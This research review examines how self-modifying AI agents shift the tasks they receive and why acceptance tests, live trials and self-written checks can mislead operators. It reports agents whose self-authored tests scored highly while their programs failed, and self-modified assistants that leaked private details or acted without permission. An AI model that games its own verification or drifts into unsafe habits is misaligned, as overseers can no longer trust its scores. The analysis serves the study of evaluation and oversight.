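The verifier in those experiments had no access to the world's response, so it could not favour updates that caused a beneficial response. Krueger and colleagues studied learning processes that do benefit from the changes they cause. They call an incentive to shift the data "present" if doing so would raise the learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would learn to exploit it given unlimited training, and "hidden" if it would not.

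In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero. Predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in the current round. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variance of the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error on one number but eliminates the error on the other, so it can reduce total error over many rounds if the removed variance exceeds 0.25. The learner passes the test if it keeps predicting zero.

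In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action and receives these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | +½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues told the learner to maximise only its current reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect.

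The basic learning algorithms passed both tests, but the results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often predicted more than 0.5 in the first test and cooperated in the second, although each was still trained only on its current loss or reward.

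Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. If an outer process rewards learners for their total over several rounds, it favours those that sacrifice some reward now for more later. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it has the benefit of that earlier cooperation when learners are compared, and selection favours it.

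The same correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer process. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from rounds that follow cooperation, and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds that follow defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and its first round followed cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

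An experiment with a simple news recommender, using ten types of reader and ten types of article, more closely resembled an acceptance test. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Every ten steps, the selection process replaced the least accurate of 20 recommenders with a copy of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster than it did without selection, but the audience's makeup and interests also changed faster.

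Better predictions alone could have caused some of the change in audiences, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders produced by the selection process shifted their audiences more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This pattern depended on the readership changing faster than individual readers' interests.

### Context swapping and later work

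As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which is a rival because the learners compete to be copied. Swapping reduced exploitation to nearly the level of the basic algorithms in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

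Swapping failed in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping doesn't suit this environment because its copies develop different audiences, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. A coding agent would have the same problem if candidates took turns in repositories that had become different from each other.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. One of the paper's authors later proposed applying the test to language models, in a post called *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. The post reports no results and explains why any results would be hard to interpret. If the experimenter describes the goal in a prompt, a model might cooperate because it is imitating people in its training text. Fine-tuning the model on current rewards would be a more direct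 test, but a capable model might recognise the game from the published paper.

In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a newer approach called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains an agent to choose actions that a human judges to be good, without rewarding the agent for their later effects. This is meant to prevent strategies that exploit a faulty reward over several steps. The method relies on the human to foresee long-term consequences when judging each action.

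### Side effects and rewarded shifts

A modification can change an agent's tasks without anything rewarding the change. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a system that summarises short passages, then summarises those summaries. Each round of training changed the summaries that later stages received, so those stages worked on text unlike their training data. Krueger and colleagues' term fits this shift, even though training did not reward the system for making its later inputs easier. More training on the first stage generally led to better-rated summaries at the next, although the researchers did not measure the shift systematically.

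If the scores that decide which version is kept include the benefits of a shift in the environment, selection rewards updates that cause such shifts, even if no version planned them. For example, if an update happens to drive away difficult work and its average score rises, the selection rule keeps it. After many rounds, the agent may have accumulated several such updates.

An acceptance test on old tasks cannot reward this kind of shift, because the candidate's effect on future tasks doesn't reach its own score. Context swapping works for much the same reason. Wang and colleagues recommend testing candidates in the worlds they induce. This would catch updates that fail after the world responds, but it would also allow a candidate to score higher by changing the world in its favor.

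Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Candidate D, a possible replacement, also solves 90% of the easy tasks but only 20% of the hard ones. Users react to D by sending fewer hard tasks, so the share of tasks that are hard falls from 20% to 5%.

| | Incumbent | Candidate D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with 20% hard | 0.780 | 0.760 | −0.020 (old-task gain) |
| Average with 5% hard | 0.870 | 0.865 | −0.005 (new-task gain) |
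| Average on its own tasks | 0.780 | 0.865 | +0.085 (before-and-after change) |

A test on old tasks would reject D. A rule that selects by the before-and-after change, as PIVOT-KG does, would accept D if the evaluations were accurate, even though D is no better at anything. Comparing D with the incumbent on the new tasks would reveal the problem, but detecting a difference of 0.005 would take a very large sample. Scoring the hard tasks separately would take a much smaller one, because D trails the incumbent by ten percentage points on those tasks.

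## Experiments on whether tested gains carry over to other tasks

The worry about acceptance tests is weaker if most accepted modifications resemble candidate A, which was better than the incumbent on both easy and hard tasks. If they improve the agent's general ability as A did, it matters much less which tasks arrive after deployment, though the average score may still fall. Researchers can check whether they do by running modified agents on tasks that weren't used to select them, without waiting for users to react.

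### Transfer between coding benchmarks

The best-known evidence for the reply comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) that keeps an archive of self-edited variants. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from GitHub repositories, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by Sakana AI, which developed the system. The Decoder reports that its success rate on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

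The developers then moved the evolved agents to a different benchmark or gave them a different language model. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports these results:

| Evolved on or with | Tested on or with | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

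In the first row, the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 89% as much on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Overfitting cannot have inflated this figure, because Polyglot scores played no part in choosing the agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or 15% of the gain from evolving on SWE-bench. Both agents had passed their own tests comfortably, and the developers could not have predicted from those tests which gain would carry over better.

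The gains also carried over between programming languages. The results with other models show that the edits did not depend on the quirks of one model, but they don't show what happens when the tasks change.

All four results are averages, but the general-ability reply holds only if the agent improves on nearly every kind of task. A score could rise from 14.2% to 28.9% even if the new agent failed every task the old one solved. That is very unlikely here, but the average could easily rise despite smaller losses on some kinds of task.

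A later system, the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also transferred well to other coding datasets and models. An agent optimised on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini reached human-level performance when tested on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5. Both datasets are subsets of SWE-bench, so the change of tasks was small.

Evidence from outside programming is weaker. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine generates its ideas for improvement with a fixed procedure that people designed for coding benchmarks. This limits how well it can improve itself in other fields.

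### Transfer of learned procedures

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, studied transfer in web research, algorithm problems, software engineering and office work. They extracted Abilities from records of agents at work. An Ability is a reusable procedure, such as a search strategy or a way of debugging, and the conditions under which it applies. They split the tasks into 528 for training and 267 for testing, so that every test task shared at least one Ability with a training task. An agent could therefore learn something useful for each test task without seeing the task itself.

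The researchers tested two harnesses, each with three language models, in four fields, for a total of 24 combinations. Skills they had curated from the training tasks raised the score in all 24. The average gains were 7.5, 10.5 and 5.8 percentage points for the three models. The skills came from the records of three other models, so they were useful across model families.

This is good evidence that general procedures exist and can transfer. However, the researchers also used their own labels to choose which skill the agent received for each test task, and a deployed agent has no such labels. The three automatic methods had to choose for themselves or do without choosing:

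- **Memento** retrieves the most similar past case. Its average gains for the three models were −2.4, +1.5 and −0.7 points.
- **ReasoningBank** retrieves a strategy that it has distilled from past attempts. Its gains were +3.6, +2.4 and +0.4.
- **GEPA** rewrites a single prompt and uses it for every task. Its gains were +1.2, +3.5 and +5.7.

Of 72 results for these methods, 17 were losses. Many of the losses may be noise, since each score has a standard error of about two to six points, but four exceed ten points. In the worst case, Memento reduced the smaller Qwen model's success rate in software engineering from 45.8% to 9.5% with a harness called Nanobot. Memento improved that model's score in the other seven combinations of harness and field, so an acceptance test that left out this combination would have approved Memento.

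*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on groups of ten business tasks. Each group is set in one simulated company with its own hidden rules, such as when an invoice expires. Agents wrote a skill file while working on five of the tasks, then attempted the other five. When agents had the correct answers while writing, the file raised scores on the other five tasks by 5.2 to 16.4 points, depending on the agent.

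The researchers then took one group each from customer management, resource planning and finance, and tried the skills written for each group on the other two. Skills written from correct answers lowered the score in five of six cases, by up to 5.0 points. Skills that an agent wrote from the scores of its own attempts raised it in three of the six, by up to 6.5 points, and never lowered it by more than 1.0. Choosing skills by a test within the original company would usually have favored those written from correct answers, which transferred worse. Each comparison used only five test tasks, run three times, so the pattern needs confirmation on more groups.

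### Instructions that suit only some tasks

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* also tested GEPA and ReasoningBank, along with Meta-Harness. After each block of training tasks from one group, the study tested the agents on separate tasks from every group. The table shows each agent's final score minus the unmodified agent's, in percentage points, averaged over all the groups in the stream.

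| What changed between blocks | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| The required way of working | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| The whole environment | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| All of these in turn | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |

Most of the final scores are gains, which gives some support to the general-ability reply, but by then the agents had trained on every group. Their scores on groups they had not yet reached are a better test of general ability, and these often fell. In the last stream, GEPA lowered the score on one kind of request by 6.8 points before the agent had trained on any such request. The first two blocks were database questions, and GEPA had added a mandatory database exploration step to the shared prompt. The agent then searched for information when it should have asked the user.

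The clearest conflict was between two groups of requests that used the same software tools and almost the same wording. Requests in the first group lacked a necessary detail, and the agent had to ask for it. Requests in the second group were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. After training on the first group, GEPA asked for the missing detail in 29.8% of cases and scored 15.5 points above the unmodified agent. After training on the second, it asked in only 11.2% of those cases and its lead fell to 2.5 points.

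ReasoningBank had the same conflict, even though it doesn't rewrite a shared prompt. By the end, it retrieved a memory from the wrong group in 52% of the requests with missing details, and its lead on those requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

Meta-Harness's validation check used only tasks from the current block, but it still reduced losses on other groups. Without it, those losses grew from 0.3 to 3.1 points in the database stream and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the stream where the way of working changed. However, the check could not protect tasks missing from the validation set. In the longest stream, an accepted edit replaced the agent's instructions to ask for missing details with instructions to act at once. The share of cases in which it asked fell from 60.8% to 8.5%, and accuracy on those requests fell by 10.2 points.

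Mixing the tasks did not help GEPA in the longest stream. Its final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9 when all four groups arrived in random order instead of in blocks, because rules for different groups still had to share limited space in one prompt. GEPA avoided forgetting in the stream where the whole environment changed. It kept all six sections from the first block and added new ones for the later blocks. In the longest stream, though, it compressed seven sections about databases into one, and its 4-point gain on one of the databases disappeared.

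### Fixes that break something else

An edit can also do harm when the tasks stay the same. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write new rules for themselves after failures. Where possible, the acceptance test replayed up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with at least some satisfactory scores. To pass, a rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures without lowering any measured score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

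Across 16 runs with four language models, the replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these, or 55%, the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged a protected case. Another 420 rules passed the replays, so 631 rules improved on the original failure, and a third of those damaged a protected case. This second share is a better indicator of general ability because it covers all useful fixes.

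The true proportion could be higher, because two protected cases cover very little of an agent's work and the test must have missed some damage. It could also be lower, because agents behave differently from run to run and a drop of 0.05 on one of several scores can occur by chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating the replay would give the same verdict.

Rules that pass one at a time can still hurt performance together. With one model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, the agent's lead over an unmodified copy fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to +0.009, +0.006 and finally −0.016, as the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues could not tell whether the rules contradicted each other or the growing amount of text distracted the model.

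This result is a warning more than an established effect. It occurred in one of the five configurations with detailed records, and a p-value of 0.022 is not very surprising with five chances to find one. Another model on the same benchmark kept its lead while its rules grew from 10 to 47. Over whole runs, the agents with rules scored higher than their unmodified copies in all 16 pairs, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study didn't include agents that adopted their rules without a test, so it can't show how much the test contributed.

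### Self-written tests in a changed game

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) found much larger failures in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They had language models write programs to play Atari games, along with the tests that judged those programs, and revise both over ten rounds. They then scored the final programs in versions of the games with hidden changes, such as sometimes repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games. All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the changed games.

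Six of these 15 had the lowest possible score in *Pong*, −21.0, which is only slightly below random play's −20.7. The other nine fell further below random play.

This result could mean that the self-written tests measured play poorly even in the original game, or that the programs worked there and failed only after the hidden changes. To tell which, someone other than the agent would have to score the final programs in the original game. The main results do not include those scores, so the figure of 15 out of 35 cannot be used to measure how poorly gains carry over to a changed game.

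Other results suggest that poor tests and unchecked edits explain a large part of it. One model ended with a perfect self-score in *Pong* but lost every point, and an occasional repeated action seems unlikely to cause that by itself. In one *Breakout* run, the hidden score fell from 17.6 to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and then fell to 12.2, while the program passed nearly all its own tests. The hidden rules were the same in every round, so the drops came from the edits. Some of those edits might still have helped in the original game.

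A smaller comparison in *Breakout* gave every method the same number of proposed edits. The average final score over four models was 7.7 when the system accepted every edit, 13.9 when it could reject edits based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 when it used the researchers' hidden test instead. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ability to reject edits. In the main *Breakout* comparison, where methods could differ in the number of proposed edits, the hidden test had a much larger advantage for several models.

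The hidden test could also be wrong. It approved one edit that raised the score on the hidden test from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score under deployment conditions from 17.6 to 13.8. The researchers had written this test, so the agent could not have made it too easy. Either the test conditions differed from the deployment conditions in a way that mattered, or the samples were too small.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on tests that use only the agent's own evidence. The probability of rejecting a good candidate plus the probability of accepting a bad one is at least $1 - TV$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between the evidence that good and bad candidates produce. The same reasoning applies to self-induced shift. If two candidates would get the same scores on old tasks and differ only in how users will react to them, the distance is zero and the two error probabilities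 add up to at least 1, so the test does no better than random guessing.

### Useful habits that become unsafe

A gain can carry over on one measure while results on another get worse. In *SEABench*, a personal assistant could change its instructions, memory or tools while handling ordinary requests. The assistant, which could then make no further changes, and an unmodified copy attempted new tasks that risked a safety failure, such as disclosing private information or acting without permission.

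The modified assistants completed 47.2% of these tasks and the unmodified ones 35.7%, so the changes helped with later work. But the modified assistants failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests, while the unmodified ones never failed. In one case, an assistant had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

The gap between 316 and zero exaggerates the usual effect because the researchers searched for tasks on which the modified assistant would fail and the unmodified one would be safe. Across all the tasks the search tried, the modified assistants failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and the unmodified ones 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer, although the search was still designed to find tasks on which the modified assistant would fail. It supports the claim that the changes caused additional failures, but neither pair of figures estimates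 how often they would occur in ordinary use.

Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. A tool's code can contain the unsafe step, which the model may not detect when choosing an action.

### What separates the edits that transferred

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness can both edit code, so editing code rather than prompts does not explain why the former's gains transferred while the latter had the smallest average gain in the drifting streams. The tasks used for selection differed more. SWE-bench contains issues from many repositories, so a trick that works in only one of them raises the score little. Meta-Harness judged each edit on part of a single block, where a rule about one database could raise the score a lot.

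Another difference is whether an edit applies only where it is useful. The curated skills in EvoAgentBench included conditions for their use, and the researchers' labels matched them to suitable tasks. Under GEPA, every task received the same prompt. The instructions "ask the user for details" and "act at once" each help in one group of tasks and hurt in the other. An instruction to ask only when a necessary detail is missing would suit both groups, but an agent that trains on one group at a time has little reason to write that condition. Failures in *SEABench* also often occurred because the agent turned a habit from one setting into a rule for all future tasks.

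None of these studies varied only the breadth of the selection tasks or only the conditions attached to an edit, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It suggests that, for each proposed edit, an operator could include test cases that look similar to the failure that prompted the edit but call for the opposite behaviour. Tayebati and colleagues chose their protected cases without regard to similarity, and they describe choosing more relevant cases as an important variant to try.

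### Tasks chosen by the experimenter

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the new tasks, so the agents influenced only what they saw within a task.

Such experiments can measure an edit's gain on each kind of task. If $g_k$ is the gain on tasks of kind $k$ and $p_k$ is the share of such tasks after deployment, then

$$\text{new-task gain} = \sum_k p_k\,g_k,$$

provided that the tasks within each kind stay alike. Memento's worst case shows how much the shares can matter. Its gains with that model and harness were 3.6 points in web research, 4.3 in algorithm problems and 3.7 in office work, against a loss of 36.3 in software engineering. If the first three are equally common, the overall gain is positive only when less than about 10% of the work is software engineering. With 5%, the agent gains 1.9 points. With 20%, it loses 4.2.

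The experiments cannot supply the shares $p_k$ for a deployed agent, because these depend on how people respond to the edit. The importance weights from covariate shift theory make the missing part precise. If $g(x)$ is the gain on task $x$, $w(x)$ is the task's weight and the overlap condition holds, then

$$\text{new-task gain} - \text{old-task gain} = \text{Cov}_{D_I}\big(w(x),\,g(x)\big).$$

The covariance is positive if the edit tends to help on the tasks that become more common, and negative if it tends to hurt on them. For candidate B it was −0.06, because hard tasks became more common and B was worse at them. If the change in tasks is unrelated to the edit's strengths and weaknesses, the gain stays the same on average.

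Whether tested gains carry over to other tasks depends partly on which tasks the experimenter chooses. EvoAgentBench included only test tasks for which the training tasks offered something useful, which favours transfer. SEABench searched for tasks where the updates did harm, which works against transfer. Switching from one database to another has no particular connection to the edit.

In practice, developers who notice that an agent has become good at small repairs may send it more of them, which increases the gain, or send it larger jobs, on which the edit does harm. Opponents in a game have a reason to look for situations a new policy handles badly, which is how apparent improvements could become losses in the poker experiments.

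## Evidence from deployed systems and live trials

To find out whether self-induced shift matters in practice, researchers need to change a deployed system and separate the effects of that change from everything else that happened at the time. They can do this on websites by randomly showing visitors different versions. For AI agents, most of the evidence so far comes from usage records, which show agents improving and people's work changing over the same months.

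### How a search engine changes what people click

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far a search engine can redirect its users by reordering results. They had no access to Google's or Bing's algorithms, so they wrote a browser extension that could rearrange a results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

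In its usual place, Google's top result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Because the extension chose the order at random, the reordering must have caused the loss. The 19-point drop from swapping two results means that the distribution of clicks moved by at least 0.19 in total variation distance. Under the worst-case bound for covariate shift, a gain of 0.02 was safe only up to a distance of 0.01.

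Under each reordering, the result placed first received the most clicks on average. Click records therefore tend to support the ranking that produced them, which makes these rankings close to performatively stable. An acceptance test that gives a candidate a higher score for placing the incumbent's most-clicked results at the top would favour the incumbent's order. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because Google's original top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

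The experiment covers only immediate reactions. Its analysis assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect the user's later searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small to make this plausible. They showed that an update can greatly change the data a platform collects, but not that it changes what people search for. They recruited the volunteers through personal contacts, although the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

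### Models retrained on their own labels

A platform's output can also become its training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a photo-tagging model. Some users post pictures online with the model's tags, and the developers later collect these tagged pictures to train the next version.

They trained real image models but simulated the feedback, choosing to have the current model label 50% or 80% of the new pictures in each round. One experiment used real photographs of activities for which 70% of the human labels were "female". The first model, trained only on human labels, predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the figure was 97%, so most of the distortion came from ordinary training before any feedback.

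Accuracy tests can favor a model that skews its own future training data. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that labels everyone a nurse is right 67% of the time, but its labels raise the share of nurses in the next training set. A model that assigns labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at two-thirds but is right only 56% of the time. An acceptance test based on accuracy would favor the first model.

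Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run distortion is at most the first model's distortion divided by the share of new data that people label. With 20% human labels, the limit is five times the initial distortion. For the activity photographs, where the initial distortion was 20 percentage points, that limit is 100 points, which is too high to be useful. Feedback did less harm in another experiment, which used synthetic images, half of them of dogs. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over about 90 rounds, and its overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points because it had more training data.

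According to Taori and Hashimoto, developers of translation and speech-recognition systems have already found machine-generated material in their training data. The simulations show what such material could do, but they do not measure how much of a deployed system's new data comes from the system itself.

### Developers who hold back tasks

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that changes in how developers choose work had made one of its own experiments less reliable. From August 2025, 57 open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. In an earlier round with tools from early 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In the new round, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits. The confidence intervals for both new estimates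 included no effect.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. Some developers also said that when they had agents, they chose different kinds of work to suit the agents' strengths.

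The missing tasks could make a large difference. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, raises the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% by adjusting for selection. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour high speedups, so 20% isn't a best guess.

Better agents probably caused some of this change. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes the growing selection mainly to higher expectations of AI. But it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to do slow work by hand. No comparison group kept the old tools and the old pay, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

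One alternative METR is considering is to give developers a fixed set of tasks. This would prevent them from holding tasks back, but it would also remove any change in which tasks they choose, so the result would be closer to the gain on old tasks.

### What people ask coding agents to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a much larger data set. The AI company used a language model to classify about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%.

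The combined share of operating software, writing and data analysis rose from about 24% to 41%, so the distribution of tasks moved by roughly 0.17 or more in total variation distance. In the example of easy and hard tasks, each candidate's advantage over the incumbent differed by 0.15 between the two kinds of task. A shift of 0.17 could therefore reduce a candidate's gain by about 0.026, enough to turn B's gain of 0.02 into a loss but not A's gain of 0.08.

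The true distance is probably larger, because tasks also changed within categories. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the estimates for building, operating and fixing software each rose by about a third or more. Success rates in sessions that produced code still went up. If the tasks also became harder, the agent improved enough to make up for it, at least by this measure, which relies on a model's assessment of the transcripts.

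The change accumulated over seven months and many product updates, so a single update might account for only a small part of it. The records also don't establish that the updates caused it. The figures compare all sessions in October with all sessions in April, and new users may have brought different work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. A better agent might also leave fewer bugs, which would reduce the need for repairs even if nobody changed their habits.

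The study of autonomy provides some evidence about timing, because it measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold was more than 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone would probably have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The threshold fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because there were many new users.

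People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests they were still watching. This comparison doesn't show that a better agent caused the change, because users might grow more trusting of an agent that never improved, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

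### Reviewers with twice as much to read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code reviewers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Developers adopted AI tools at different times. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. The company reached its target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than human reviews did, and human reviewers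 increasingly approved changes without comment.

A change in how reviewers judge patches can affect an agent's score even if its tasks stay the same. Suppose a company judges its coding agent by the share of its patches that reviewers accept. If busy reviewers begin to approve patches they would once have questioned, the score rises even though the agent has not improved, and it can no longer be compared with earlier scores. If the shares of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, there would be no clear sign that the lighter review let more bad code through.

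The comparison is strong evidence that adopting AI increased output, although developers chose when to start and how much to use it. It doesn't show that improvements in the agents had the same effect. Three new models came out during the study, but the records don't show who used which one, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects. The company had also set a target for more pull requests, which may have caused some of the pressure on reviewers.

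*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. An operator therefore can't assume that more AI-written code will make reviewers either stricter or more lenient.

### What a live trial adds and misses

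In a live trial, an operator gives the candidate to a random share of users and compares them with users who still have the incumbent. Both groups experience the same outside events, which removes much of the confounding in usage records. The trial also includes real tasks and users' early reactions.

A live trial's result depends on when the operator randomizes. If the operator randomly assigns each user to an agent, users can change which tasks they submit in response to that agent. Randomly assigning each task after the user submits it gives both agents the same mix of tasks. METR's experiment used this second method, but it randomized whether AI could be used rather than which agent did the task. An operator can combine the two methods by first assigning users to agents, then giving the incumbent some of the tasks submitted by the candidate's group.

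In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the share of hard tasks eventually rises from 20% to 60%. A short trial might end when that share has reached only 25% among users with the candidate.

| Comparison | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's average in its own group minus incumbent's average in its own group | +0.058 | −0.018 |
| Both agents on tasks from the candidate's group | +0.088 | +0.013 |
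| Both agents on the eventual mix, with 60% hard tasks | +0.14 | −0.04 |

The first row gives the before-and-after change so far, and the second gives the new-task gain. Candidate B appears worse in the first row only because its users have started sending harder tasks. It is still the better agent on the tasks received so far, but it won't be once more than one-third of tasks are hard. The trial ends too early to reveal that change unless the operator scores the hard tasks separately.

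Small trials also miss effects that depend on how many people use the candidate. Suppose giving a new coding agent to every developer would double the work of the company's reviewers. If 5% of developers use it in a trial, the reviewers' workload rises by only about 5%, and the review process still fits the incumbent. Even this small effect largely cancels out when the operator compares developers with and without the new agent, because the same reviewers handle patches from both groups.

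### When both groups supply training data

An A/B test is a live trial that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system. The two groups can influence each other through a model that learns from both. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) examines this problem for video recommendations.

Suppose an old ranking rule shows 20% long videos and a new one would show 30%. In a trial with equal groups, 25% of the videos shown are long. If the platform trains its prediction models on all these data, both rules rely on models trained on 25% long videos. After a full release, the new rule would rely on models trained on 30%. The trial therefore tests both rules with a mix of training data that would not exist whether the platform released the new rule or kept the old one.

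Si proposes weighting each data point by how likely it was to come from each group. In this example, a long video has a 60% chance of coming from the new rule's group, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen video, so its weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Multiplying the pooled 25% by 1.2 gives 30%, the share of long videos that the new rule would produce alone. In practice, a second model has to estimate these probabilities from video and user features.

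Si tested the method in simulations with 1.28 million users per trial and repeated each trial 100 times. The table shows results for the share of short videos. A false alarm is a difference detected between two groups that used identical rules, which should occur in about 5% of such trials.

| Training during the trial | Average error in the estimated effect | Actual spread of estimates | Standard error the trial reported | False alarms |
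|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 4% |
| No retraining | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Separate data for each group | −0.003 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 45% |

With pooled data, the average error was 18 times the trial's reported standard error, so the operator would have been very confident in a wrong estimate. Stopping all retraining didn't solve the problem, because the platform would retrain after a full release. Separate training removed most of the average error but made the results vary far more than the reported standard error suggested. Weighting had the smallest average error but still produced far too many false alarms for this measure. For viewing time and the share of videos watched to the end, its false alarm rates were closer to the target, at 9% and 11%.

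The results come entirely from simulated users, so they show that the problem can occur but not how large it is on a real platform. A coding agent would have the same problem if the operator fine-tuned both versions on their combined logs, or if both wrote to a shared memory file. Keeping each version's logs and memory separate would prevent this, but each version would have less to learn from.

### Staged release and rollback

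A staged release extends the live trial. The operator might start with employees, move on to 1% of users, then 10%, and continue only if the measurements stay within limits set in advance. Otherwise, the operator rolls back to the incumbent. If the candidate's advantage shrinks as more people use it, the two groups may be affecting each other, and Si cites research that uses gradual releases to detect this. But the advantage may also shrink because users' reactions change over time, so the operator should compare different shares of users during the same period where possible.

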